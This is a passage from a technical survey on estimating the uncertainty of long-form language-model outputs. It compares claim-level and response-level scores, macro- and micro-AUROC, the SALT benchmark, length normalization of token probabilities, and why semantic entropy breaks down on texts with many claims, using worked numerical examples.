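One possible fix is to count only the samples that support or contradict a claim, ignoring those that don't mention it. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (2024) tested this on biographies by Llama 3 8B, and the AUROC for claims fell from 0.83 to 0.64. Omission is apparently a useful sign of error on average, even though it misleads in cases like Wayne's.

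### What a cut-off throws away

Using AUROC on whole biographies requires a cut-off for factual precision. With a cut-off of 0.5, biographies with precisions of 0.51 and 0.98 get the same label, while those with 0.49 and 0.51 get opposite ones. Ranking the first pair in the wrong order therefore doesn't lower an uncertainty score's AUROC, but ranking the second pair in the wrong order counts as a full error.

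The choice of cut-off can also decide which score wins. Suppose four biographies have precisions of 0.95, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.20, and two scores each put one neighbouring pair in the wrong order:

| Order from most to least confident | AUROC, cut-off 0.7 | AUROC, cut-off 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Score X: 0.80, 0.95, 0.60, 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Score Y: 0.95, 0.60, 0.80, 0.20 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

Score X's only mistake is to rank two biographies in the wrong order. At a cut-off of 0.7, both biographies count as right, so the score still looks perfect. At 0.9, only one of them does, so the mistake counts against it.

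Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty in Language Models*, found such reversals with real scores. They tested GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA and graded its answers from 0 to 1 by word overlap with the reference. When they counted answers above a cut-off as correct, sequence probability looked worse than the other scores at cut-offs below 0.2 but best at cut-offs above 0.8. They know of no principled way to choose the cut-off.

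These were short answers, whose intermediate grades come mostly from wording. In a biography, an intermediate grade reflects a real mixture of true and false claims, so applying a cut-off to it probably discards more important information.

Their alternative, rank-calibration, needs no cut-off. It tests whether average correctness falls steadily as uncertainty rises. If it does, the tenth of outputs with the lowest uncertainty also has the highest expected correctness, and the same holds for any other fraction. The rank-calibration error measures how far a score departs from this pattern. Rank-calibration works with proportions, but it still rates each text as a whole and doesn't show where the errors are.

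### When one score is enough

Defenders of response-level scores can argue that one number is enough for the many systems that only decide whether to show an answer, withhold it or pass the question on, since these systems never need to locate an error. *Calibrating Long-form Generations from Large Language Models* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes such a use, in which a cheap open model answers first and the system calls a more expensive one only if confidence in the first answer is low.

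A single number is also easier to read than many signals scattered through a text. *U-Lens* (2026), a paper on how people manage uncertainty in long responses, notes that existing methods give everyday users little help in interpreting such signals.

The reply is sound for decisions about whole texts, but the score needs a definite meaning. Huang, Liu and colleagues note that a confidence of 50% in a long answer is ambiguous. It could mean that the answer is certainly half true, or that it is equally likely to be entirely true or entirely false. The second case can arise when a model can't determine which of two people with the same name a question is about. A system that should show only answers that are at least 80% correct should never show the half-true answer, but the other answer has an even chance of being acceptable.

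Because a text can be partly correct, some researchers estimate a probability for each level of correctness. One of their methods compares an answer with several other samples and uses the spread of the similarities as the probability distribution. They evaluate this method partly by selective F1, which combines precision and recall in picking out answers above a chosen level of correctness.

On ASQA, a set of questions with long answers, a baseline with one self-consistency score had a correlation of 0.27 with correctness. A version that kept the distribution had the same correlation, but its selective F1 at the 80% level was 0.34, compared with 0.05 for the baseline. A different measure of similarity raised the selective F1 to 0.62. Two scores can rank answers equally well but differ greatly in how well they help decide which answers to show.

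A system that needs only one score for a whole text may still do better to build it from scores for individual claims. In *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations*, semantic entropy had a rank correlation of 0.42 with the factual precision of Llama 3 8B's biographies. A response-level score built from the share of samples that support each claim had a correlation of 0.80. For Mistral 7B, the figures were 0.44 and 0.75.

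How to combine claim scores depends on the decision they will inform. Bouchard and colleagues found that using the lowest claim score instead of the average reduced the correlation with factual precision by 0.10 to 0.17 on average. This makes sense because factual precision is an average, so one doubtful claim in 24 barely changes it. But if a single false claim could do serious harm, such as a wrong dose in a medical report, factual precision is the wrong target, and the lowest score may be the better warning.

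### Comparing claims across texts and within one text

Even when each claim has its own score, the scores may not separate true claims from false ones within a text. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) distinguishes two measures that expose this problem. Macro-AUROC pools claims from all texts and gives the probability that a random true claim has higher confidence than a random false one. Micro-AUROC makes the same comparison only between claims from the same text.

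The names can mislead readers, because in much of machine learning "macro" means averaging over groups and "micro" means pooling. Amit and colleagues take the terms from Wang and colleagues, who report both versions without saying which term refers to which.

Suppose text A has ten claims, of which nine are true, and a method gives all ten a confidence of 0.9. Text B also has ten claims, of which three are true, and the method gives all of them 0.3. Pooling the texts gives 12 true and 8 false claims, which form 96 pairs. A tie earns half a point:

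| True claim from | False claim from | Pairs | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 63 | 63 |
| A | A | 9 | 4.5 |
| B | B | 21 | 10.5 |
| B | A | 3 | 0 |

The macro-AUROC is 78/96, or 0.81. The micro-AUROC is 0.5 in both texts, because every comparison within a text is a tie. The method's scores therefore distinguish the better text from the worse one but don't show which claims in either text are false.

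The expected calibration error doesn't reveal the problem either. Of the claims with a confidence of 0.9, 90% are true, and of those with 0.3, 30% are true, so the error is zero. Filtering also looks successful, because dropping the less confident half of the claims raises accuracy from 60% to 90%, but this deletes all of text B.

The two measures can also disagree in the other direction. If the method gives true claims a confidence of 0.5 and false ones 0.4 in text A, but 0.9 and 0.8 in text B, the micro-AUROC is 1 in both texts. The macro-AUROC is only 0.34, because the false claims in B get more confidence than the true ones in A. These confidence scores would be excellent for marking doubtful claims within a biography, but useless with one cut-off for all biographies.

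One can work out how much macro-AUROC a response-level score can earn without locating anything. Suppose all texts have the same number of claims, and each claim simply gets the true factual precision p of its text. Then

macro-AUROC = 0.5 + (average of |p − p′|) / (4 × p̄ × (1 − p̄))

where p̄ is the mean precision, and p and p′ are the precisions of two texts drawn independently at random, so that the same text can come up twice. In the example, the average difference is 0.3 and the mean is 0.6, which gives 0.81 again. If precision were spread evenly from 0 to 1, the result would be 0.83. The more the texts differ in accuracy, the less a high macro-AUROC says about locating errors.

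*Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* reports that models which look well calibrated for whole responses are worse calibrated for claims. Part of this gap comes from how one of its measures, the Brier score, is calculated. The score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, so lower is better. In the two-text example, it is 0 for whole texts and 0.15 for claims, although the confidence is perfectly calibrated at both levels. A claim is either true or false, so a confidence of 0.9 always differs from the outcome.

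The gap in expected calibration error is more informative, since in the example this error is zero for both whole responses and individual claims. On Llama 3 8B's biographies, the best claim-level method had an error of 0.056 for whole responses and 0.10 for claims. The method gave some claims too much confidence and others too little, and averaging over a response partly cancelled these mistakes.

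### SALT and exact long answers

Micro-AUROC is hard to measure on biographies because the labels for individual claims are unreliable. Amit and colleagues avoid this problem with SALT, a benchmark presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. Each of its tasks has one correct long answer, which a program computes in advance. The six main tasks are multiplying matrices, computing the Kronecker product of two matrices, predicting the output of a Python function, deducing truth values from logical formulas, replacing each letter of a DNA sequence with its complement, and listing every word in a passage that belongs to a given category.

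The benchmark divides an answer into atoms, the smallest items that have meaning on their own, and lines, which are larger groups. In matrix multiplication, an atom is one number and a line is one row. An item is correct only if it exactly matches the item in the same position in the true answer. The main tasks have 1,748 prompts and nearly 55,000 atoms, and Amit and colleagues tested more than 50 models on them.

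Confidence ranked lines better than atoms, and the difference in macro-AUROC was statistically significant (p < 10⁻⁸ in a paired test across models). Within single answers, the micro-AUROC for atoms was between 0.45 and 0.7 for many models, so some were no better than guessing at picking out their own wrong items. More accurate models didn't rank their items noticeably better than less accurate models did. Calibration was less sensitive to the size of the unit and, if anything, slightly better for atoms.

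The SALT results cast serious doubt on whether splitting long text into smaller units will make short-answer scores work. Splitting separates true claims from false ones, but the score must still differ between them. In SALT, the confidence values of correct and incorrect atoms overlapped heavily. The labels were exact, so the grading mistakes that lower AUROC on biographies can't explain the overlap.

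Some of the weakness may come from how SALT defines an error. Suppose a model has to list the colours in "roses are red, violets are blue and watermelons are red and green". The correct answer is "red blue red green". A model that misses the first colour and writes "blue red green" gets no credit, because each word is in the wrong position. The model may have good reason to be confident that "green" is in the passage, but SALT treats that confidence as a mistake.

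Amit and colleagues also tried aligning the sequences before grading, which raised measured accuracy, especially in the logic task. They prefer grading by exact position because a number in the wrong row of a matrix is an error. They don't claim to have fully explained why atoms are harder to rank than lines. The gap was large for listing words and fairly small for DNA.

The benchmark also leaves out much of what makes biographies difficult. Its answers are not prose, and most of its tasks involve computation or copying from the prompt and require little recall of facts about the world. Most of the scores it tests come from token probabilities, and the rest come from asking the model about its answer. It doesn't test agreement between sampled responses, which semantic entropy and LUQ rely on. The low micro-AUROCs are therefore evidence that token probabilities are poor at identifying wrong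 items in structured answers, but they only suggest that other scores might also do poorly on biographies.

### Sentences and claims in biographies

In Bouchard and colleagues' experiments, scoring claims worked better than scoring sentences, and not only with the entailment measure. For every model, the best claim-level score beat the best sentence-level score on both the biographies and the scientific and geographical texts. On Gemini-2.5-Flash's biographies, the best AUROCs were 0.80 for claims and 0.68 for sentences.

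Sentences are also hard to score because they can mix true and false claims. For Gemini-2.5-Flash, 72% of claims were correct, but only 46% of sentences were. With about five claims per sentence, only about 20% of sentences would be correct if errors were independent. If false claims never shared a sentence with true ones, 72% of sentences would be correct. The actual 46% lies between these figures, so errors cluster, but many sentences still mix true and false claims.

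If 28% of claims are false and all of them fall in the 54% of sentences marked wrong, roughly half of the claims in those sentences are false. A sentence score therefore has the same problem as a biography score, on a smaller scale, because it can cover both true and false claims.

The 0.80 comes from comparing claims across different biographies as well as within the same one, so it is not the chance of telling a true claim from a false one in the same biography. Some of it may come from identifying the people about whom the model is more accurate. If precision varied across biographies with a standard deviation of 0.20 around a mean of 0.72, the formula above would give about 0.78 to a score that gave every claim its biography's precision. That standard deviation is an assumption, and no real response-level score matches the precision exactly. But without a micro-AUROC, we cannot tell how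 much of the 0.80 comes from locating errors.

The same doubt applies to the accuracy Bouchard and colleagues gained by filtering out low-confidence claims. A single cut-off for all biographies could produce much of that gain by removing most claims about obscure people.

The SALT and biography results therefore contradict each other less directly than they seem to, because they come from different kinds of score as well as different kinds of text. Bouchard and colleagues' best claim-level scores use agreement between samples, which Amit and colleagues didn't test. Finding out whether the text or the score matters more would require running both kinds of score on both kinds of text.

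Even in prose, scoring the smallest units doesn't always work best. Bouchard and colleagues also tested scores computed by turning each unit into a question, asking the model that question several times and measuring how well the answers agree. On biographies, these scores worked better with sentences than with claims for all five models. For Gemini-2.5-Flash, the best AUROCs were 0.68 for sentences and 0.65 for claims.

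They attribute this to claims that are too small to make good questions. The claim that Katherine Ryan was an actor leads to the question "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?" But she is also a comedian, writer, presenter and singer, so a model can give a different correct answer each time and look uncertain. Asking "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" reveals the answer. The original sentence lists all five professions, and a question about the whole list has one correct answer.

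## What length does to sums and averages of token probabilities

Sequence probability, perplexity and mean token entropy each combine a number from every token in a text into one score, without assessing individual claims. The score therefore depends partly on how many tokens there are. Adding the numbers and averaging them cause opposite problems.

### Adding up log-probabilities

A summed log-probability can only fall as a text gets longer, whether or not the text is true.

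Suppose ordinary tokens have a log-probability of −0.2, which is a probability of about 0.82. A true answer of 6 tokens then has a log-probability of −1.2, and a true biography of 300 tokens has −60. If 3 tokens of the short answer are instead a wrong date that the model was unsure of, each with a log-probability of −3, the answer's total falls to −9.6. By this measure, the false answer is still far more certain than the true biography.

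Comparing biographies only with other biographies doesn't fully solve the problem. The wrong date lowers the sum by 3 × 2.8 = 8.4, and 42 extra ordinary tokens lower it by the same amount. A true 342-token biography therefore gets the same score as a 300-token biography with a wrong date.

*Language Model Cascades* (2024) describes what this means for systems in which a small model answers first and passes difficult cases to a larger one. A system that decides by summed log-probability favours short outputs, even when longer ones are better. One reason, the paper suggests, is that the model's probability for each token is only an imperfect estimate, and the errors build up over a long output.

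### Averaging them

With length normalization, ordinary text has a mean of −0.2 at any length. The wrong date lowers the mean of the 6-token answer from −0.2 to −1.6, a shift of 1.4. In the 300-token biography, the mean falls from −0.2 to −0.228, a shift of only 0.028. In general, if an error covers k tokens, and each has a log-probability lower than usual by d, then

shift in the mean = k × d / N

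where N is the number of tokens in the text. The biography is 50 times as long as the answer, so the error has one fiftieth of the effect.

A shift of 0.028 is noticeable only if the mean varies little for other reasons. If token log-probabilities vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.5, the mean of N of them has a standard deviation of 0.5/√N, which is 0.20 for 6 tokens and 0.029 for 300. The wrong date therefore shifts the mean by about seven standard deviations in the short answer, but by only about one in the biography. Real biographies also differ in style and subject, which would make the error even harder to see.

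The wrong date is hard to detect from the score because the score also includes 297 tokens that have nothing to do with it. The date lowers the sum by 8.4, but the sum has a standard deviation of 8.7 for other reasons. Dividing by length doesn't cause this problem, since the sum and the average rank biographies in the same order when every biography has exactly 300 tokens. *Language Model Cascades* likewise notes that both sums and averages can mask individual tokens about which the model is very unsure. It adds that averaging can over-correct for length, so that the system passes on too many short outputs.

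Dilution is a serious problem for catching a single wrong date, but it matters less for predicting factual precision, which a single false claim also barely changes. If a tenth of the tokens belong to errors like the wrong date, the mean falls by 0.28 whether the text has 30 tokens or 3,000. Dilution alone therefore can't explain why perplexity often correlates so weakly with the factual precision of biographies.

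### Tokens that carry wording

A token's probability measures how predictable the token is, and most of what makes a token hard to predict may have nothing to do with the facts. *MARS* (Bakman, Tao and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that is asked which planet is known as the Red Planet and answers "Mars is known as the Red Planet". Only "Mars" answers the question. The other words mostly repeat the question, but they make up most of the tokens being averaged.

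Even the tokens within a name are not equally informative. A model might write "Shakespeare" as "Shake" followed by "-speare", and once it has written the first token, the second is almost certain. Bakman and colleagues tested how much this matters with a score that gives each phrase in an answer its own weight. On TriviaQA, with Llama 2 7B, the score had an AUROC of 0.75 when all of a phrase's weight went to its most uncertain token, and 0.70 when it went to the least uncertain one.

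The same could happen with the wrong date. If the model is unsure of only the first of the date's three tokens, and the other two have the usual log-probability of −0.2, the biography's mean shifts by 0.009 instead of 0.028.

Different wordings also split the probability of a fact, as with "1154 BC" and "In 1154 BC", and the effect grows with the number of claims. Suppose a model is certain of all 24 claims in a biography but can phrase each in three equally likely ways. There are about 280 billion versions of the biography, all true, and each has a probability of about 3.5 × 10⁻¹². The choice of wording alone lowers the log-probability by 26.4, slightly more than three wrong dates would.

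This loss can change how texts rank because some subjects allow more freedom of wording than others. If the model had only two ways to phrase each claim, the loss would be 16.6. The two biographies would then differ by 9.7 from wording alone, which is more than the 8.4 lost to a wrong date. A biography with a wrong date could therefore easily get a higher confidence score than an accurate one whose wording can vary more. Averaging doesn't help, because if both biographies have 300 tokens, wording changes the mean by 0.032 and the wrong date changes it by only 0.028.

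### Weighting tokens by relevance

One reply is to keep the average but give more weight to the tokens that matter. MARS, which stands for Meaning-Aware Response Scoring, replaces the equal weights of length normalization with

wᵢ = 1/(2N) + uᵢ/2

and multiplies each token's log-probability by its weight before adding them up. The importance uᵢ is between 0 and 1 and sums to 1 over the answer. To find it, Bakman and colleagues remove one phrase at a time and use a model built for grading answers to judge how much the removal matters, given the question. A phrase whose removal matters more gets more importance, which its tokens share equally. To save computation, they then train a small model to divide an answer into phrases and assign their importance in one step.

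Shifting Attention to Relevance (SAR) uses a similar idea. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) calls ordinary length normalization a heuristic and describes SAR's token-level version as a weighted average. Each token's weight depends on how much leaving it out changes the meaning of the question and answer.

Weighting helps on short answers. Bakman and colleagues tested MARS with five models on three sets of questions. It improved length-normalized probability in every case, by 2.8 AUROC points on average and up to 5.8. It improved entropy over samples by up to 6.2 points, but improved semantic entropy, which already deals with some of the variation in wording, by no more than 1.5.

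The gains were smaller on medical questions, whose answers often need several sentences of explanation. On 415 of these questions, MARS raised the AUROC of length-normalized probability from 0.624 to 0.629 and that of semantic entropy from 0.629 to 0.645. With or without MARS, all the scores performed worse than on general-knowledge questions. Bakman and colleagues suggest that longer answers may explain this, but the subject and the model were also different. They left open-ended questions to future work.

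The formula shows why weighting might do less for a biography. In the 6-token answer, the date is the only important phrase, so it gets all of the importance, and its three tokens have a combined weight of 0.75. The wrong date then shifts the score by 2.1 instead of 1.4. In a biography with 24 equally important phrases, the date has a combined weight of only 0.026 and the shift is 0.07, which is more than twice the shift in a plain average but still tiny. The request "Tell me about Ramesses IV" makes nearly every fact about him relevant, so relevance can separate facts from filler but can't identify the false fact.

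The result could also be worse than a plain average, because MARS converts the effect of removing each phrase into importance with a function that greatly exaggerates differences. If removing one phrase has an effect of 0.90 and removing another has an effect of 0.85, the first gets about 150 times the importance of the second. One phrase could therefore get nearly all the importance in a biography. If the wrong date is in a different phrase, it shifts the score by only 0.014, half as much as it would shift a plain average.

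There is little direct evidence on SAR here either. *TokUR* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tests it on long mathematical solutions, but adapts it by having the model verify each solution several times and scoring those attempts. The results therefore don't show how well SAR works when it weights the tokens of the long text itself.

### Measuring the trend and removing it

Another approach corrects the final score for length rather than adjusting individual tokens. In *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) first measured how strongly common uncertainty scores depend on output length. They used eight sets of translations into English, one-sentence summaries of BBC articles from XSum, and solutions to school arithmetic problems from GSM8K. For each dataset, they fitted a straight line that predicts the score from the length.

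The table shows the slopes of uncertainty and output quality against length for Llama 3.1 8B. The scores and lengths are rescaled, so the signs and relative sizes of the slopes matter more than the units. A positive slope means that longer outputs have higher uncertainty or, in the last row, higher quality.

| | German–English translation | Summaries | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.45 | 0.14 | 0.42 |
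| Perplexity | −0.08 | −0.26 | −0.11 |
| Mean token entropy | −0.11 | −0.28 | −0.10 |
| Lexical similarity | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| Quality of the output | −0.03 | 0.06 | −0.28 |

Uncertainty based on sequence probability rises with length on all three tasks, as expected of a sum over tokens. Perplexity and mean token entropy fall as length increases, even though both are divided by length to remove its effect. The same pattern holds for the other models and translation sets, and nearly all the trends are statistically significant.

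Average uncertainty per token falls as outputs get longer, probably in part because the first tokens are harder to predict than the rest. If the first 5 tokens each have a log-probability of −1 and all later ones have −0.2, the mean is −0.6 for an output of 10 tokens but −0.3 for one of 40. The longer output looks more certain, even if the two are equally accurate.

An uncertainty score can be right to change with length, because quality can change with length too. The quality of the German–English translations barely changes with length, so a good uncertainty score shouldn't change much either. In arithmetic, longer solutions are more often wrong, probably because harder problems need more steps. Uncertainty should therefore rise with length, but perplexity falls. Longer summaries are slightly better, so uncertainty should fall a little, but perplexity falls too steeply.

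To remove the trend, Vashurin and colleagues take a set of outputs and fit the line

û(y) = α × length(y) + β

which gives the uncertainty one would expect from length alone. The corrected score is the difference between the actual and expected uncertainty:

corrected u(y) = u(y) − û(y)

In the biography example, the line would have a slope of 0.2 per token. A true biography of 300 tokens has an uncertainty of 60, and one of 342 tokens has 68.4. Both are the expected values for their lengths, so both corrected scores are 0. The 300-token biography with the wrong date has an uncertainty of 68.4 when 60 is expected, so its corrected score is 8.4. The correction separates it from the true 342-token biography, which has the same plain sum.

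When quality does depend on length, this version would also remove a useful signal. For such tasks they fit a second line, q̂(y), that predicts quality from length, and subtract it as well:

corrected u(y) = u(y) − û(y) − q̂(y)

If longer outputs tend to be worse, q̂ is lower for them, so subtracting it raises their uncertainty relative to shorter outputs. Unlike the first version, the second needs a set of outputs labeled for quality. It also needs uncertainty and quality to be on comparable scales, because a quality score between 0 and 1 would hardly affect a summed log-probability of −60.

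On translations graded by COMET, a model that rates translation quality, the correction raised PRR by an average of 0.09 for sequence probability, 0.08 for mean token entropy and 0.05 for perplexity. With MetricX, another quality measure, the gain for sequence probability was 0.18. Some individual results improved much more, such as Llama's translations from Finnish, where the PRR of sequence probability rose from 0.19 to 0.47 under COMET.

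Corrected averages still outperformed corrected sums. For Llama, corrected mean token entropy had the highest PRR on all eight translation sets under COMET. Dividing by length and then removing the remaining trend apparently works better than removing the trend from a sum.

On summaries, the correction's average gains were only 0.01 to 0.03. On arithmetic, perplexity gained 0.09 and mean token entropy 0.08, but sequence probability gained nothing. This fits the slopes in the table, where the averages trended in the wrong direction but uncertainty from sequence probability already rose as accuracy fell. The correction did little for lexical similarity, which doesn't use token probabilities.

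None of these tasks closely resembles writing a biography. Factual precision tends to fall in longer texts, so biographies would probably need the second version of the correction, and someone would have to label enough of them to fit the line. The correction also doesn't reduce dilution, because the wrong date still adds 8.4 to a score that varies by about 8.7 for other reasons.

### When dividing by length helps

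Length normalization can still be useful. Malinin and Gales tested six scores with and without it on two sets of English-to-German translations and three sets of speech transcripts. Normalization raised the PRR in all 30 comparisons.

Some of the gains were large. The PRR of the score based on output probability rose from 0.31 to 0.47 on news translations and from 0.27 to 0.67 on meeting transcripts, which were difficult for a system trained on recordings of people reading books aloud.

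It probably helped that they graded transcripts by word error rate, which divides the number of mistakes by the number of words, much as an average over tokens divides by the number of tokens. The length of a transcript or translation also depends mostly on the input, so a sum penalizes an output simply because the speaker or writer said more.

Malinin and Gales also used the scores to detect inputs unlike the training data, such as sentences with their words in random order. Normalization helped here too, with one clear exception. When they gave French sentences to the English-to-German system, normalizing the probability-based score lowered its AUROC from 0.51 to 0.22. An AUROC this far below 0.5 means that the normalized score usually indicated more certainty for French inputs than for English ones.

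Their explanation is that the system often copied the French words into its output with high confidence. Copying was more likely to fail at some token in a longer sentence, and the models in the ensemble would disagree strongly at that token. If they are right, the exception arises because a sum preserves this disagreement, while an average dilutes it with many confidently copied tokens.

The system copied German sentences too, but for German, normalization slightly worsened the two scores for total uncertainty and improved all four scores for disagreement between the models. Malinin and Gales think copying was probably far more pronounced with French.

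Length normalization should matter little when all outputs are short, and some evidence supports this. *Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Large Language Models with Incoherence-adjusted Semantic Volume* (2026) presents UMPIRE, a score for models that handle images as well as text. Adding length normalization to UMPIRE made only small, inconsistent differences on short answers about images. On long-form generation, the normalized version outperformed every other method in the comparison.

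The tests in *TokUR* show that the effect can depend strongly on the score. TokUR makes small random changes to a model's weights, measures how uncertain the resulting predictions are at each token, and adds up the results. Zhang and colleagues compared summed and averaged versions of several scores on long solutions to math problems. The table gives the AUROC for Llama 3.2 1B on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems.

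| Score | Averaged over tokens | Summed over tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| TokUR, total uncertainty | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Self-Certainty | 0.71 | 0.24 |
| DeepConf | 0.72 | 0.26 |

Self-Certainty measures how far the model's prediction at each token is from giving every possible token the same probability. DeepConf uses the log-probabilities of the few most likely tokens. Both scores need averaging to work well, but averaging makes log-probability almost useless.

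Solution length explains why the summed log-probability does better than the average. Zhang and colleagues also tried a score that ignores the model and gives more confidence to shorter solutions. Its AUROC was 0.76, because long solutions were much more likely to be wrong. A summed log-probability falls with every token, so it also gives long solutions less confidence. It does only slightly better than counting tokens, and averaging removes most of this length effect.

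Self-Certainty is a confidence score that adds a positive amount for each token, so its sum gives long solutions more confidence when they should get less. Reversing its ranking would change the AUROC from 0.24 to 0.76, the same as for length alone. For this model, the reversed score's AUROC is also within 0.002 of length's on both of the other problem sets, so summed Self-Certainty seems to do little more than count tokens.

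Whether to normalize therefore depends on the score and on how length relates to errors in the task. A sum can work well on mathematics because mistakes are more common in long solutions, and badly on translation because length is only weakly related to quality.

In *TokUR*, averaged token scores selected less accurate biographies than random choice would have. Zhang and colleagues had Qwen 2.5 3B write biographies from the FActScore set, then kept the half ranked most confident by each score. Factual precision was 52.4% for all the biographies, 45.0% for the half chosen by mean log-probability and 41.9% for the half chosen by mean token entropy.

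The half chosen by TokUR's total uncertainty had a precision of 60.4%. However, TokUR is a sum, so it may have chosen shorter biographies, which tend to be more precise. The comparison didn't include a plain sum of log-probabilities or length alone, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from length. The poor result for averages may be specific to this small model, since length-normalized probability tracked precision fairly well for GPT-4o-mini in Bouchard and colleagues' experiments.

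## Why grouping answers by meaning fails on texts with many claims

On short answers, semantic entropy removes much of the effect of wording on token probabilities. But it groups two sampled answers together only if each implies the other.

Grouping by meaning puts two answers in the same group only if each implies the other. This condition is much harder to meet for texts with many claims. If one biography of Ramesses IV contains a single claim that another biography doesn't imply, the two go into separate groups, even if they agree about everything else.

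### Ten samples in ten groups

Suppose two sampled texts match on each claim with probability 0.9, independently of the other claims. They then match on all k claims with probability 0.9ᵏ, which is 90% for one claim, 59% for five, 12% for twenty and 0.5% for fifty.

The effect on the entropy depends on how the samples fall into groups. A simple assumption is that each sample gives either the usual version of a claim or a version that no other sample gives. Samples with the usual version of every claim then form one group, and every other sample is alone. If m of ten samples are in the shared group, the version of semantic entropy that uses shares of samples is

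SE = log 10 − (m/10) log m

which reaches its ceiling of log 10, or 2.30, when every sample is alone. The table gives the average entropy for a well-known subject, on which samples match with probability 0.9 per claim, and an obscure one, on which they match with probability 0.6. The last column is the chance that the obscure subject gets the higher entropy, with ties counted as half.

| Claims per text | Well-known subject | Obscure subject | Chance of ranking them correctly |
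|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 0.72 | 1.98 | 0.99 |
| 20 | 1.83 | 2.30 | 0.96 |
| 50 | 2.27 | 2.30 | 0.58 |

A few extra claims make the ranking easier, because they give the samples about the obscure subject more chances to disagree. At twenty claims, the obscure subject's uncertainty score is at its maximum and the well-known subject's is most of the way there. At fifty, both scores are at the maximum and the ranking is little better than guessing. The biographies Zhang and colleagues studied averaged 36 to 52 claims, depending on the model.

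Grouping fails at fewer claims if samples match less often. If the match rate for the well-known subject were 0.8 per claim, two texts of twenty claims would match completely only 1.2% of the time. Ten samples form 45 pairs, so the expected number of matching pairs would be about 0.5.

All these figures assume that claims match or fail independently of each other. If the twenty claims always matched or failed together, perhaps because the model sometimes describes a different person with the same name, the chance of a complete match would be 90% instead of 12%. If they matched or failed in four independent blocks of five, it would be 66%. But if every pair of texts differed on exactly two of the twenty claims, no two texts would match completely, even though the match rate per claim would still be 0.9. False claims clustered within sentences in the biographies that Bouchard and colleagues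 studied, which suggests that disagreements cluster too and that 12% is too low.

Using only ten samples also limits how high the uncertainty score can go. Suppose a model has two equally likely versions of each doubtful claim. Five doubtful claims give 32 possible texts and a true entropy of 3.47, while twenty give about a million texts and a true entropy of 13.9. Entropy estimates from ten samples would average about 2.12 and 2.30.

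McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, found that ten samples usually underestimate semantic entropy even on short answers. Their correction borrows from ecology, where researchers estimate how many species a survey has missed. If n samples fall into k groups, and f of the groups contain only one sample, the estimated number of possible meanings is

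kn / (n − f)

On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions with up to 15 accepted answers each, a correction built on this estimate cut the mean squared error from 1.64–2.04 to 0.69–0.83, depending on the model. When every sample is in its own group, however, f equals n and the formula divides by zero. The groups then carry no information, and McCabe and colleagues fall back on Lin and colleagues' eigenvalue score, which uses degrees of similarity.

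### Splitting starts with short answers

Longer answers tend to fall into more meaning groups, even when they are much shorter than a biography. Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Beyond Semantic Entropy*, sampled Llama 3.1 8B's answers to questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. For answers of up to 14 words, average answer length had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the number of groups. Length probably doesn't explain all of this correlation, because harder questions may lead to answers that are both longer and more varied.

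As the number of groups approaches the number of samples, the entropy computed from each group's share of the samples approaches the same value whatever the answers are. The version based on token probabilities still varies, but with one text in each group it becomes an entropy over individual texts, so the effects of length and wording that grouping was supposed to remove return.

Some of this splitting has little to do with the number of facts. In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) compared 1,000 pairs of correct answers of very different lengths, such as "It is Paris" and a full sentence about the capital of France. Entailment models gave the pairs an average similarity of 0.29, where 1 means the same answer.

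Grouping by meaning can separate two correct answers that differ only in precision. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, one answer gives the launch date of BSkyB's digital service as 1998 and two give it as 1 October 1998. The full date implies the year but not the reverse, so the answers form two groups, and their entropy is 0.64 instead of zero.

Extra details can also put answers that agree on the main point into different groups. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) describes a system that samples answers to "What is the capital of Australia?" Almost all the samples agreed on the capital, but several that correctly named Canberra added invented details, such as the wrong region, and the entropy reached its maximum. The developers fixed this by extracting a short answer from each sample before grouping.

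The high entropy was a mistake if the score is for judging only the capital, but it would have been a reasonable warning about the full text, since the added details were false. The fix works because the question identifies which part of the text is the answer, which a request for a biography doesn't do.

If the rule is relaxed so that texts match when they agree on, say, at least 19 of 20 claims, text A can match text B and B can match text C without A matching C. This happens when A differs from B on one claim and B differs from C on another, so that A and C differ on two.

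Kuhn and colleagues save time by comparing each new answer with only one member of each group, which is safe when two answers either share a meaning completely or not at all. Under the relaxed rule, the entropy would depend on the order of the texts. If B comes first, A and C both join it and the entropy is zero. If A comes first, B joins it but C doesn't, and the entropy is 0.64.

Nguyen and colleagues avoid the problem by not grouping at all. For n answers, their uncertainty score is

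−(1/n) Σᵢ log Σⱼ exp(f(aᵢ, aⱼ)/τ)

where f is the similarity of two answers and τ controls how much the most similar answers dominate. With a suitable constant for f within groups and minus infinity between them, the formula gives back semantic entropy. With graded similarities, two texts that agree on 19 claims count as closer than two that agree on none. The score did better than semantic entropy on question answering, summaries and translation, but all the outputs were single sentences. It also needs a measure of similarity that responds to the facts, which is hard to find for long texts.

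### When every biography looks alike

Researchers often measure the similarity of two texts by the cosine of the angle between their embedding vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way. *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (2024) proposes averaging this similarity over all pairs of samples instead of grouping the samples. In one of its examples, a test for two-way implication separates two accurate descriptions of what happens when ice is heated because they give the information in a different order.

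Cosine similarity has the opposite weakness, since it can rate contradictory answers as similar. Hoche and colleagues rewrote correct answers, changing only the key fact. Each rewritten answer contradicted the original, yet the pairs averaged a cosine similarity of 0.91. The embeddings mostly reflected the topic and wording that the two versions shared.

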